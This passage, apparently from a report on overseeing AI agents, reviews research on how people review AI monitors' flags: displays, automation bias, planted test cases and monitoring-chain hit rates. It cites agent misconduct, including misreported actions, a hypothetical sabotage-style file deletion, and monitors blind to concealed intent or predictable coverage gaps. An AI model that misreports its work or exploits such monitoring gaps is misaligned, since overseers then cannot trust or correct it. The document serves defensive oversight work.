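A confidence score seems to have helped in the beer experiment but done harm in the DeepMind one, possibly because the beer reviewers saw the full range of scores and could use low ones to decide which answers to doubt. Some said they used a cut-off, usually above 80%. The DeepMind raters saw only sentences on which the checker's confidence was 75% or lower, so the score did little to help them distinguish between cases.

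Flag reviewers are in a similar position if a filter passes on only the most suspicious cases. If every flag in the queue scores between 90 and 100, a reviewer may find a 94 alarming even if flags with that score are no more likely to be correct than those scoring 91. Before showing scores, a team should check that they separate correct flags from false ones within the queue, as with graded flags. If they don't, the team can still use them to decide which flags reach the queue.

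### Showing people what an agent has done

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied decisions much closer to flag review. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

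Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They used one of four displays.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
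| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last display quoted the user's restriction and described what the action would do, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It included no verdict, so people had to notice for themselves that the action broke the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts better may have helped further, but the estimated gain of 7.9 percentage points over the full log has a 95% interval from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. Better organisation did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as people approved seven of 30 such requests with each display.

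People also became more willing to refuse. Counting refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and refusal of a safe one as a false alarm, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last display, while the criterion fell from 0.75 to 0.19. So the display improved people's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, but part of the drop in unsafe approvals came from greater caution. None of the displays included a verdict, so the experiment can't show what adding one would have done.

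The extra information took longer to read, even though it made the right answer easier to find. A team shouldn't reject a display only because it slows reviewers down, since the reviewers may be doing checks they previously skipped.

A shorter display can save time without improving decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record people use to check an agent's web research. Their 12 participants found errors faster with the new version but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across these studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

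In an earlier study by the same team, a participant believed an agent's log entry that it had added three items to a shopping basket, but the browser showed only two. A flag about an agent should therefore show the commands the agent ran and the computer's output, and clearly label anything that is only the agent's own description.

### From AI critics to automated reviewers

OpenAI tried a different kind of help when it trained a model called CriticGPT to write comments on faults in computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared CriticGPT with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language. CriticGPT found more of the bugs planted for the study. Reviewers who started from its comments were more thorough than reviewers working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone.

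The reviewers mostly removed the critic's bad comments and less often added their own. Together with the critic, they reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic did alone. If people reviewing flags behave the same way, they will be better at clearing false flags than at finding what the monitor missed.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that the critic, which has since been replaced, was unsuitable for practical use. Its successor can search a whole codebase and run code, and it reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI. The developers let it miss some problems to reduce false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

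Programmers change their code after 52.7% of the review tool's comments, which suggests that they find many of the comments useful but doesn't measure how many are correct. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could take a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. This is the same mistake as assuming that an AI's behaviour is safe because a monitor didn't flag it.

OpenAI has since taken people out of many decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional mode in which a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve actions outside a coding agent's restricted workspace. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval and the reviewing agent refused seven. The coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals, leaving three for the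 user.

The reviewing agent gives its reasons to the coding agent, which uses them to look for a safer approach. An explanation that helps the coding agent may be a poor one for a person judging whether the refusal was right. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the system doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, so people and other monitors still have to look for that.

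### Two displays for one deletion

Suppose a monitor flags an agent for deleting files at the end of a test run. One display could lead with the monitor's verdict:

> **Probable sabotage. Suspicion score: 91 out of 100.**
> The agent deleted 38 result files that the user had told it to keep. It may have been trying to hide a failed test.

Another could show the instruction and the relevant lines of the transcript:

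> **File deletion**
>
> The user's instruction was "Clear out last week's test run, but keep the result files" (line 3). The AI ran a command to copy 38 result files from the test folder to the archive (line 188), and the computer's output reported that 38 files were copied (line 189). The AI then ran a command to delete the test folder and everything in it (line 212). The archived copies have not been checked for completeness.

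The agent deleted 38 result files from the test folder, but it had copied them to the archive first. A reviewer who sees only the verdict would have to find line 188 in the transcript to learn about the copies. With the evidence display, they only need to confirm that the copies are complete before dismissing the flag.

The strongest argument for leading with the verdict is that people follow correct advice more often. When the checker was right, participants in the DeepMind study were right 86% of the time if they saw its reasoning and verdict, compared with 79% if they saw only search results and quotations. They did better with only the search results and quotations when the checker was wrong (64% compared with about 45%). The experiment with agents' requests also supports quoting the user's instruction and linking to the log.

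As a rough illustration, if these figures held for the 57 flags that survive the filter in the hypothetical pipeline, about seven of which are correct, the verdict display would catch about half a real case more on average but cause nine or ten more needless escalations. This trade is worthwhile if missing a real case costs more than about 20 times as much as a needless escalation. In the earlier cost example, it cost 100 times as much.

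So a persuasive verdict could reduce expected losses even while increasing over-reliance. But a team can get the same caution by telling reviewers to escalate when in doubt, without making them worse at telling real cases from false flags. In the fact-checking figures, sensitivity to whether the checker was right was about 0.85 for people working unaided, 0.95 with the reasoning and verdict, and 1.2 with the quotations. If reviewers who saw only evidence escalated as many false flags as those who saw the verdict, the standard model predicts they would catch about 90% of real cases instead of 86%. The effects may differ in size for flags about agents, but the calculation is a reason to start with evidence and a low bar for escalation.

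The verdict may still be useful once the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The score can stay hidden and determine the order of the queue.

The quality of an evidence display depends on which lines the monitor selects. If the monitor had left out lines 188 and 189, the remaining lines would have implied the same wrongdoing as the verdict while looking more objective. The monitor should therefore have to search for lines that count against its flag, and the display should link to the full transcript. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) also recommends telling reviewers when evidence is out of date or missing, which is the purpose of the "not checked" line.

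*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether a monitor can identify important choices that an agent didn't bring to the user's attention, and point to evidence that the user can check. A team can run a similar test on its own settled cases by marking the lines that decided each case and counting how often the monitor's display includes them. It should count lines that cleared the agent separately from lines that incriminated it, because a monitor built to find misconduct may be much worse at finding evidence of innocence.

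## Preparing reviewers and ordering their judgement

A team can hide the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. It can also hold reviewers accountable for their decisions, have them work in pairs, train them on the monitor's failures and have them practise without the monitor. Experiments have tested these procedures on students, pilots, doctors and online workers, but not on people reviewing flags about AI agents, so the evidence applies to flag review only by analogy.

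### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they followed an AI. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some people had to answer first and could then revise after seeing the AI's answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison designs showed the advice and an explanation at once, and a third gave no advice.

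| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice delayed, on request or after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people using them still did much worse on cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with these designs and 72% with immediate advice, so the designs made good advice less useful.

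That loss could matter more in flag review than it did with meals. If the same changes applied to the 57 flags that remain after the filter in the hypothetical pipeline, the team would avoid about eight needless escalations but miss about 0.4 more real cases. This would do more harm than good if missing a real case is 100 times as bad as a needless escalation. A team that asks reviewers to decide first should therefore also set a low threshold for escalating.

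Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so making reviewers wait briefly before they see the monitor's output may work as well as asking for their own answer first. Asking for their answer first also gives the team the record it needs to measure the monitor's influence.

People found the three designs more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted the designs slightly less, though those differences could have been due to chance.

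The benefit also varied with how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among those who scored high on this trait and from 50% to 37% among those who scored low, but only the high scorers' drop was statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient about three times as often as they did with immediate advice. The groups differed more clearly in how often they also chose the best replacement, which improved significantly only among high scorers.

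High scorers also liked and trusted these designs less. A team that drops a procedure because its most thoughtful reviewers complain about it might be dropping something that helps them.

### Independence and stubbornness

The case for having reviewers judge a transcript before seeing the monitor's verdict is that their judgement adds more information if the monitor hasn't influenced it. If, as before, a reviewer finds 80% of unsafe transcripts and 5% of safe ones suspicious, the reviewer escalates about eight of the 57 filtered flags, and 70% of those are real.

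If the reviewer sees the verdict first and, because of it, escalates a quarter of the transcripts they would otherwise have passed, they escalate about 20 flags, of which 30% are real. They catch slightly more of the real cases (85%), but they could have done that by lowering their own threshold for escalating. On the standard signal detection model, lowering the threshold would raise their false alarm rate from 5% to about 7%, whereas deferring to the verdict raises it to 29%.

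Hiding the monitor's verdict from reviewers doesn't make them fully independent, because they still know that it flagged the case. The team could mix unflagged transcripts into the queue without saying which is which, but adding one for every flagged transcript would double the reading time.

A reviewer who decides before seeing the monitor's verdict may then defend a mistake. Someone who has just written "routine clean-up" has a reason to look for flaws in a verdict that disagrees. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who had answered first seldom switched to the AI's advice when it was correct. But no group saw the advice first, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of this reluctance came from having already answered.

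Recording a probability instead of a yes or no might help, because moving from 5% to 20% is easier than admitting an error, but this is a guess. There is better evidence for asking a second person. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, when the AI was right and a person disagreed with it, that person switched to the AI's answer only about half as often as a second person who hadn't seen the answer would have agreed with it. But the second person would also have rejected far fewer of the AI's wrong answers. A second reader is therefore most useful for flags that would do much more harm if wrongly dismissed than if needlessly escalated.

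### Answering for accuracy

Whether accountability helps seems to depend on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Other kinds of accountability did not reduce these errors.

Results for professionals are less encouraging. In the experiment with the false fire warning, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied how accountable they made the pilots. This had no significant effect on performance, although pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors. Professional pilots may feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter's instruction adds little. Flag reviewers are professionals too, so a team shouldn't expect much from just telling them that they are accountable.

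The aid's reliability may also matter. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students searched for targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid unless they were accountable.

In flag review, accountability for accuracy has to cover both wrongful dismissals and needless escalations. Reviewers who hear only about missed cases can protect themselves by escalating everything, and those who hear only about wasted investigations can protect themselves by dismissing flags. Whoever checks a decision should judge it on the evidence available at the time, not on how the case turned out.

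Reviewers may also have incentives to approve too readily. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose that nobody should oversee an agent whose output they benefit from approving, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Both proposals are sensible, but they rest on earlier research and the paper does not test them. Barring the engineer who runs an agent from reviewing it also has a drawback, because that engineer often knows best what the agent was allowed to do. One compromise is to let the engineer supply evidence but not make the decision.

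### Two people watching the same aid

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka et al. (2000) tested whether a second person helps prevent automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment that compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone on the simulated flight task. Both students in each pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments. One also steered and pressed the buttons, while the other worked through two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

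Two-person crews and individuals, taken together, missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong prompts. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, they would both miss only about 10%. An improvement that large would very probably have shown up with this many crews, so the partners' errors can't have been independent. Both relied on the same aid, and the arithmetic took up some of the second student's attention. People may also try less hard when they share a job, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as the same people made alone.

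A companion study at NASA found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

Flag review can avoid some of these problems because two people can read the same transcript separately. Suppose each reader catches 80% of real cases and has a 5% false alarm rate, as before, and either can escalate. If their errors were independent, together they would catch 96% of real cases, with a false alarm rate just under 10%. For the 57 filtered flags, that means catching about one more real case and making two or three more needless escalations, plus a second reading of every transcript.

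Real readers will do worse than this, because they tend to find the same cases hard. The calculation also holds only if neither reader sees the other's answer. A second reader who receives the transcript with the note "looks fine to me, please confirm" is in much the same position as the student co-pilot.

### Letting reviewers see the monitor fail

People check an aid more carefully after it has failed them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it.

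At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start, two (5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 44 who had never seen it fail, nine (20%) did. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because only 11 students made the error.

The early failure affected students' checking for longer than it affected their reported trust in the aid. In the groups that worked longest, students who had seen the failure later checked 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust fell sharply and then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, while their checking stayed near its highest level. The session lasted about two hours, so we can't tell from this whether one bad experience would keep a reviewer careful for months.

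Manzey and colleagues also asked students what they had seen as soon as they accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. Of the 11 who followed the aid's diagnosis, six had skipped a reading they needed. The other five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them couldn't recall them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway, a pattern Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias.

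An earlier experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Eleven of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they usually did, while those who missed it did not.

Asking reviewers to summarise the deciding passage in a few words is a better check that they read it than a record that they opened it. This takes perhaps half a minute per flag and makes it harder to open the passage without reading it.

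Training on one kind of failure may not protect people against another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a similar simulation. Some experienced the alarm failing to go off, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the failures later overlooked fewer problems when the alarm was silent, but they were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, as three-quarters of all participants did.

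In another experiment from the same laboratory, published in 2008, people who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. About a fifth of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Flag reviewers see plenty of false flags in their daily work, so training should focus on unsafe actions that the monitor passed and correct flags that looked false. Trainers can use settled cases and let reviewers make the mistake before seeing the answer. They should also say how common each failure is, because a session made up entirely of misses could lead reviewers to trust the monitor too little.

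### Telling people about automation bias

An explanation takes less effort to provide than experience, but it achieves less. When Skitka explained automation bias to students, they followed fewer of the aid's wrong prompts but missed just as many events when the aid was silent.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results of the space capsule experiment are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", but they also suggest that the right training can substantially reduce one form of the bias.

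The EU's AI Act relies on awareness to address what it calls automation bias. Article 14(4)(b) says that providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk AI system to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain why it mentions only this one.

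The duty applies only to high-risk systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, some of those products themselves, and systems used in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, with some exceptions. A monitor that reads the work of a company's own coding agents would not ordinarily be high-risk. The Act as adopted applied the duty to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it. A team with a high-risk system should therefore check the date in force for its type.

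The duty also falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, while the deployer, the organisation that uses it, controls many causes of automation bias. A provider can design the screen and write the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement should include making those people aware of the bias.

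They also warn that providers may think giving notice is enough to meet the duty. Skitka's results show that notice alone could achieve little. It might lead people to follow fewer wrong flags, at least during a training session, but there is no sign that it would make them look for problems the monitor hasn't flagged. The duty's wording may even encourage reviewers to miss these problems, because it refers to a system's output, and few reviewers would think of a missing flag as output.

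Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so awareness of automation bias should not be enough if it has no effect. They want the Act's accompanying technical standards to refer to the current state of research. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, though they expect legislators to find it too expensive.

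Enforcement would be difficult in any case, because a single bad decision rarely proves bias and the correct answer is often in dispute. The paper suggests that experts could examine the information given to overseers and the time stamps on their decisions. It also points out that a provider worried about liability might encourage people to reject the system's output too readily, which for a flag reviewer would mean dismissing correct flags.

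### Keeping the ability to work without the monitor

The procedures above depend on reviewers being able to do the job well when they pay attention. Reviewers may lose that ability after using a monitor for a long time.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the system was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

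Losing skill is one explanation for the fall, but the study was observational and can't rule out others. The patients seen before and after the AI arrived may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres also performed more colonoscopies in total after it arrived, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The doctors might also have needed time to readjust on the days they worked without the AI. If so, their detection rate should recover after a few sessions, whereas a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use the AI and then compare everyone's unaided performance.

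The first space capsule experiment did use separate groups, and it suggests that people lose practice mainly in what the machine takes over. One aid only diagnosed faults, a second also recommended what to do, and a third carried out the repair once the student approved it. When students returned to manual work, the group that had used the third aid had not improved at keeping the system stable, but the other groups had. All the groups kept improving at diagnosis even though every aid diagnosed faults for them, probably because students still had to check the diagnoses.

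By analogy, someone who reads flagged transcripts all week should remain good at judging flagged actions. They get much less practice at finding unflagged unsafe actions, because the monitor does the searching. They may also become less familiar with the kind of work the agents do. An engineer who no longer writes code, for example, could eventually find it hard to tell clumsy code from code that was deliberately weakened.

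Mitchell and colleagues think this problem is general, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They propose regular practice without AI help, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also recommend enforced breaks and sharing long or high-stakes oversight among several people. Much of the evidence they cite consists of findings about people who use AI to write or program, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration, so it is uncertain how quickly flag reviewers would decline.

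Unaided practice needs cases that contain enough unsafe behaviour to find, such as settled cases with the monitor's marks removed. A reviewer who searched real unflagged transcripts would almost never find anything, and would mostly learn that searching is pointless. Rotating reviewers into writing code every third month maintains their technical skill, but the team then needs 50% more reviewers to cover the same queue.

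### A review shift

The procedure below puts the more promising measures in order for a reviewer who has ten flags to read in a shift. The sequence as a whole is untested. For individual steps, "tested" means an experiment in another field supports the step, unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Judge two settled cases on which the monitor or an earlier reviewer failed, such as a missed action and a correct flag that looked false. Then see the answers. | Tested for a single early failure in a simulated control room. Repeating it every shift is untested. |
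| Open a flag with the verdict and score hidden. Read the user's instruction and the relevant lines. | Tested in fact-checking, and partly in decisions about agents' actions. |
| Record the probability that the case is unsafe, and write what the deciding line says. | Answering before seeing advice is tested. Using a probability and restating the line are untested. |
| Reveal the verdict and score. Write down what would have to be true for the monitor to be right. | Untested. |
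| Dismiss or escalate according to the team's bar. If the flag is serious and the reviewer disagrees with the monitor, send it to a second reader who sees neither judgement. | Untested as a procedure. Calculations from existing data suggest that the second reader would accept more correct flags and more false ones. |
| In two of the ten transcripts, chosen at random, read everything outside the flagged passage. | Untested. |
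| Take a break after five flags. | Untested for flag review. |
| Search one settled transcript from which the team has removed the monitor's marks, and compare the result with the known answer. | Untested as a way to preserve skill. |
| Explain two randomly chosen decisions to a colleague who judges them on the evidence available at the time. | Mixed. Accountability for accuracy helped students, but imposed accountability did not help pilots. |

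The settled cases, the full readings and the discussion all take time away from reviewing the queue. If the shift is too short to fit them in, the team can do them weekly and spread them across reviewers. The team should still record a first judgement for every flag, which takes only about a minute.

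## Testing reviewers with planted cases and dividing the work

A team can measure how well its monitor and reviewers work by planting cases with known answers and counting how many they get right. The results can also help the team decide which cases people need to read. Most of the evidence comes from airports, which test baggage screeners this way. The direct evidence about AI agents is mainly one company's trial with five transcripts and an experiment in which people checked an agent's code without a monitor.

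### What companies have tested so far

Developers test their monitors much more than they test the people who read the flags. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research report that Apollo planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's reviewing agent would miss. They know of no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag.

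Anthropic came closest in April 2026. Its staff had made five transcripts of misbehaviour for an internal exercise, and the monitor that reads prompts flagged all five. Anthropic also inserted them into a day's traffic to test the filters and summarising tool that decide what researchers see, and four of the five got through.

Four out of five is compatible with any true rate from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also regularly changes the filters without measuring how many unsafe cases the new ones let through, so even a precise result would soon have been out of date. The trial did not cover what happens once a researcher starts reading.

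In 2026 GovAI concluded that outsiders can't judge how effective offline monitoring is from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. As far as it knew, no other company had published anything on the subject. Anthropic's figures on synthetic attacks were mostly for its monitors and not for the filters behind them, and OpenAI's comparison with employees' own reports may cover only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies:

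1. report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
3. report the share of those that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real agent might attempt.

The first three shares multiply. Suppose a company monitors 80% of its agents' work, the monitor and filter pass 72% of the unsafe transcripts in that work to reviewers (as in the hypothetical pipeline), and reviewers escalate 70% of those. The chain then catches 0.8 × 0.72 × 0.7, or about 40%, of all unsafe transcripts. If the company published only its monitor's 90% hit rate, the chain would look more than twice as effective as it is.

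That calculation assumes agents misbehave as often in monitored work as elsewhere. Anthropic thinks its own gaps in coverage probably act like a fixed reduction in the hit rate, because it doubts that its model would exploit them. It concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps.

The time to detection depends on how busy reviewers are. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if one incident produced 5,000 flags, people who read 50 transcripts a week would take years to clear them, though reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency. A team could test the effect of a backlog by planting a case behind a sudden batch of flags and timing how long reviewers take to reach it. It won't learn much about this effect from one case planted in a quiet week.

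### What to plant

Testing a reviewer takes three kinds of case, one for each of the main ways a reviewer can go wrong.

| Planted case | Right response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, and the monitor flags it | Escalate | The reviewer dismisses correct flags |
| Safe, and the monitor flags it | Dismiss | The reviewer follows wrong flags |
| Unsafe, and the monitor doesn't flag it | Find it and escalate | The reviewer trusts silence too much |

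Each type of planted case needs its own score. A reviewer who escalates every flag gets full marks on unsafe flagged cases and none on safe flagged ones. A reviewer who reads only the passages the monitor marks could do well on both types and still find none of the unsafe cases it didn't flag.

Where the team inserts a case also determines which steps it tests. Suppose the team puts 100 unsafe transcripts into the agents' ordinary traffic. The monitor flags 90, the filter passes on 72, and reviewers escalate 50. The team learns that the chain caught half the cases, and that the monitor missed 10, the filter dropped 18 and reviewers failed to escalate 22. If the team had put the cases straight into the review queue, it would have learned only about the last step.

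Planted cases that the monitor doesn't flag need different handling, because reviewers would rarely open one by chance. The team can add them to a sample of unflagged transcripts that reviewers are due to read. It can also take a transcript that the monitor flagged for something harmless and insert the unsafe action a few hundred lines after the flagged part.

A team can get unsafe cases by adapting its own past incidents or by using transcripts from models trained or instructed to misbehave. Anthropic tested its monitors on both kinds of material. Safe flagged cases are easy to collect from real traffic once investigators have confirmed the innocent explanation.

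Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted cases and step in as soon as a reviewer decides on one, so that investigators don't waste a day on it. The reviewer should also have to identify the line that led to the decision. Otherwise, a reviewer who escalates a planted sabotage case because of an unrelated spelling error gets credit for finding the sabotage.

### What airports have learned

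Bombs and guns almost never appear in passengers' bags, so baggage screeners get little practice at finding them and little feedback. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this exposes screeners to threats more often, gives them regular feedback and lets the airport measure each screener's hit rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

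Pistillo and colleagues point out a similar requirement in medical testing, where American clinical laboratories must process samples from patients alongside samples whose results the tester knows but hasn't disclosed.

Planted cases can look planted in the airport system, and a flag review team would probably have the same problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images from one European airport. After adjusting for how they had picked the images, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

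Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the projected weapons. If they caught all of the unrealistic third, they must have caught about 82% of the rest and missed about 18%, compared with 12% overall. The realistic images may also have been easier to spot than a carefully hidden weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system probably overestimates how many real threats screeners would detect. They still consider it a fair way to compare screeners, because those who catch more of the projected weapons also do better in a separate certification test.

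In an AI agent's transcript, the equivalent of the gun on the purse is sabotage that is unrelated to the agent's task or that the agent announces in its reasoning. The equivalent of the floating weapon is a file name or date that doesn't fit the project. Reviewers may start looking for these faults, which would improve their scores but make them worse at the job.

At the airport, 65% of images with a weapon among loose items in a tray looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with a weapon in a packed bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using packed bags more often, but keeping some trays so that screeners keep checking them. By the same reasoning, a planted action is probably more convincing in a long, messy transcript than in a short one, but a team should still plant some in short ones.

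Another approach is to prepare complete images in advance and check their quality, but this works only where screeners can't see the real bag. Complete transcripts are just as easy to check, but reviewers can often look up the project or message the employee whose agent it was. A careful reviewer would soon discover that the project and the employee don't exist. Running the test in a real project, with its owner's agreement, avoids this problem.

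A team can check whether reviewers recognise planted cases by asking them to guess which of their recent cases were planted. If they guess no better than chance, the cases are probably realistic enough. If they do better, the team should report the hit rate separately for the cases reviewers didn't recognise. Even that rate may be too high, since Pistillo and colleagues expect people to behave differently whenever they suspect a test.

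### How planting changes the queue

Planting unsafe cases makes them more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. In the hypothetical pipeline, about seven of the 57 filtered flags (13%) are correct. Adding five planted flags that are also correct would raise that to 20%. Reviewers may then catch more of the real cases too, which is one reason airports plant test cases.

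The measured hit rate applies only while the planting continues, so a team that stops after a good two-week test can't rely on that score afterwards. It would do better to plant a few cases every week indefinitely, so that reviewers always work under the conditions in which they were tested.

Alternatively, the team could keep the share of correct flags at 13% by adding about 35 wrong flags along with the five correct ones. Reviewers would then have to read about 97 transcripts instead of 57, and the added workload might change their performance more than the extra unsafe cases would have.

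Reviewers who expect a test may also escalate more readily, so the team needs planted wrong flags even if it cares mainly about missed sabotage. If reviewers escalate more of the correct flags but also dismiss fewer of the wrong ones, they may have become more cautious rather than better at telling the two apart, which the signal detection measures would show.

### How many planted cases a test needs

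If reviewers miss a share m of unsafe cases, their chance of catching all of 60 planted ones is (1 − m)⁶⁰. When m is 5%, that chance is 4.6%. So if reviewers catch all 60, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For any number of planted cases with no misses, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

A score with some misses is less precise. If reviewers miss six of the 60 planted cases, the best estimate of their miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

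Splitting the cases by kind of misconduct increases the uncertainty. Suppose the 60 cases cover four kinds, with 15 of each. A perfect score on the 15 cases of falsified research is still consistent with a miss rate of 18% for that kind. If those 15 are lightly edited copies of one incident, the team may learn little more from them than from a single case.

Comparing individual reviewers takes the most planted cases. A team needs about 200 cases per reviewer to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone who catches 90% of unsafe cases from someone who catches 80%. At five cases per reviewer each week, that takes 40 weeks. Most teams will therefore have to test the group as a whole, and they should be slow to praise or retrain anyone based on a dozen cases.

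The team also has to plan for cases that drop out before review. In the hypothetical pipeline, only about 43 of 60 unsafe transcripts reach a reviewer.

### Why asking reviewers isn't enough

Asking reviewers how sure they are would take much less work than planting cases. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's confidence tracks what they find. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the checks on screen, and a comment exposed the fault. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, so it passed those checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

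Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but confidence barely varied. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. On average, those who fixed the defect were only about 0.2 to 0.3 points more confident than those who missed it.

People did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge didn't reveal the defect, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have, by leaving a balance that should have been zero. In 35 of the 71 tasks, people produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what the evidence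 meant.

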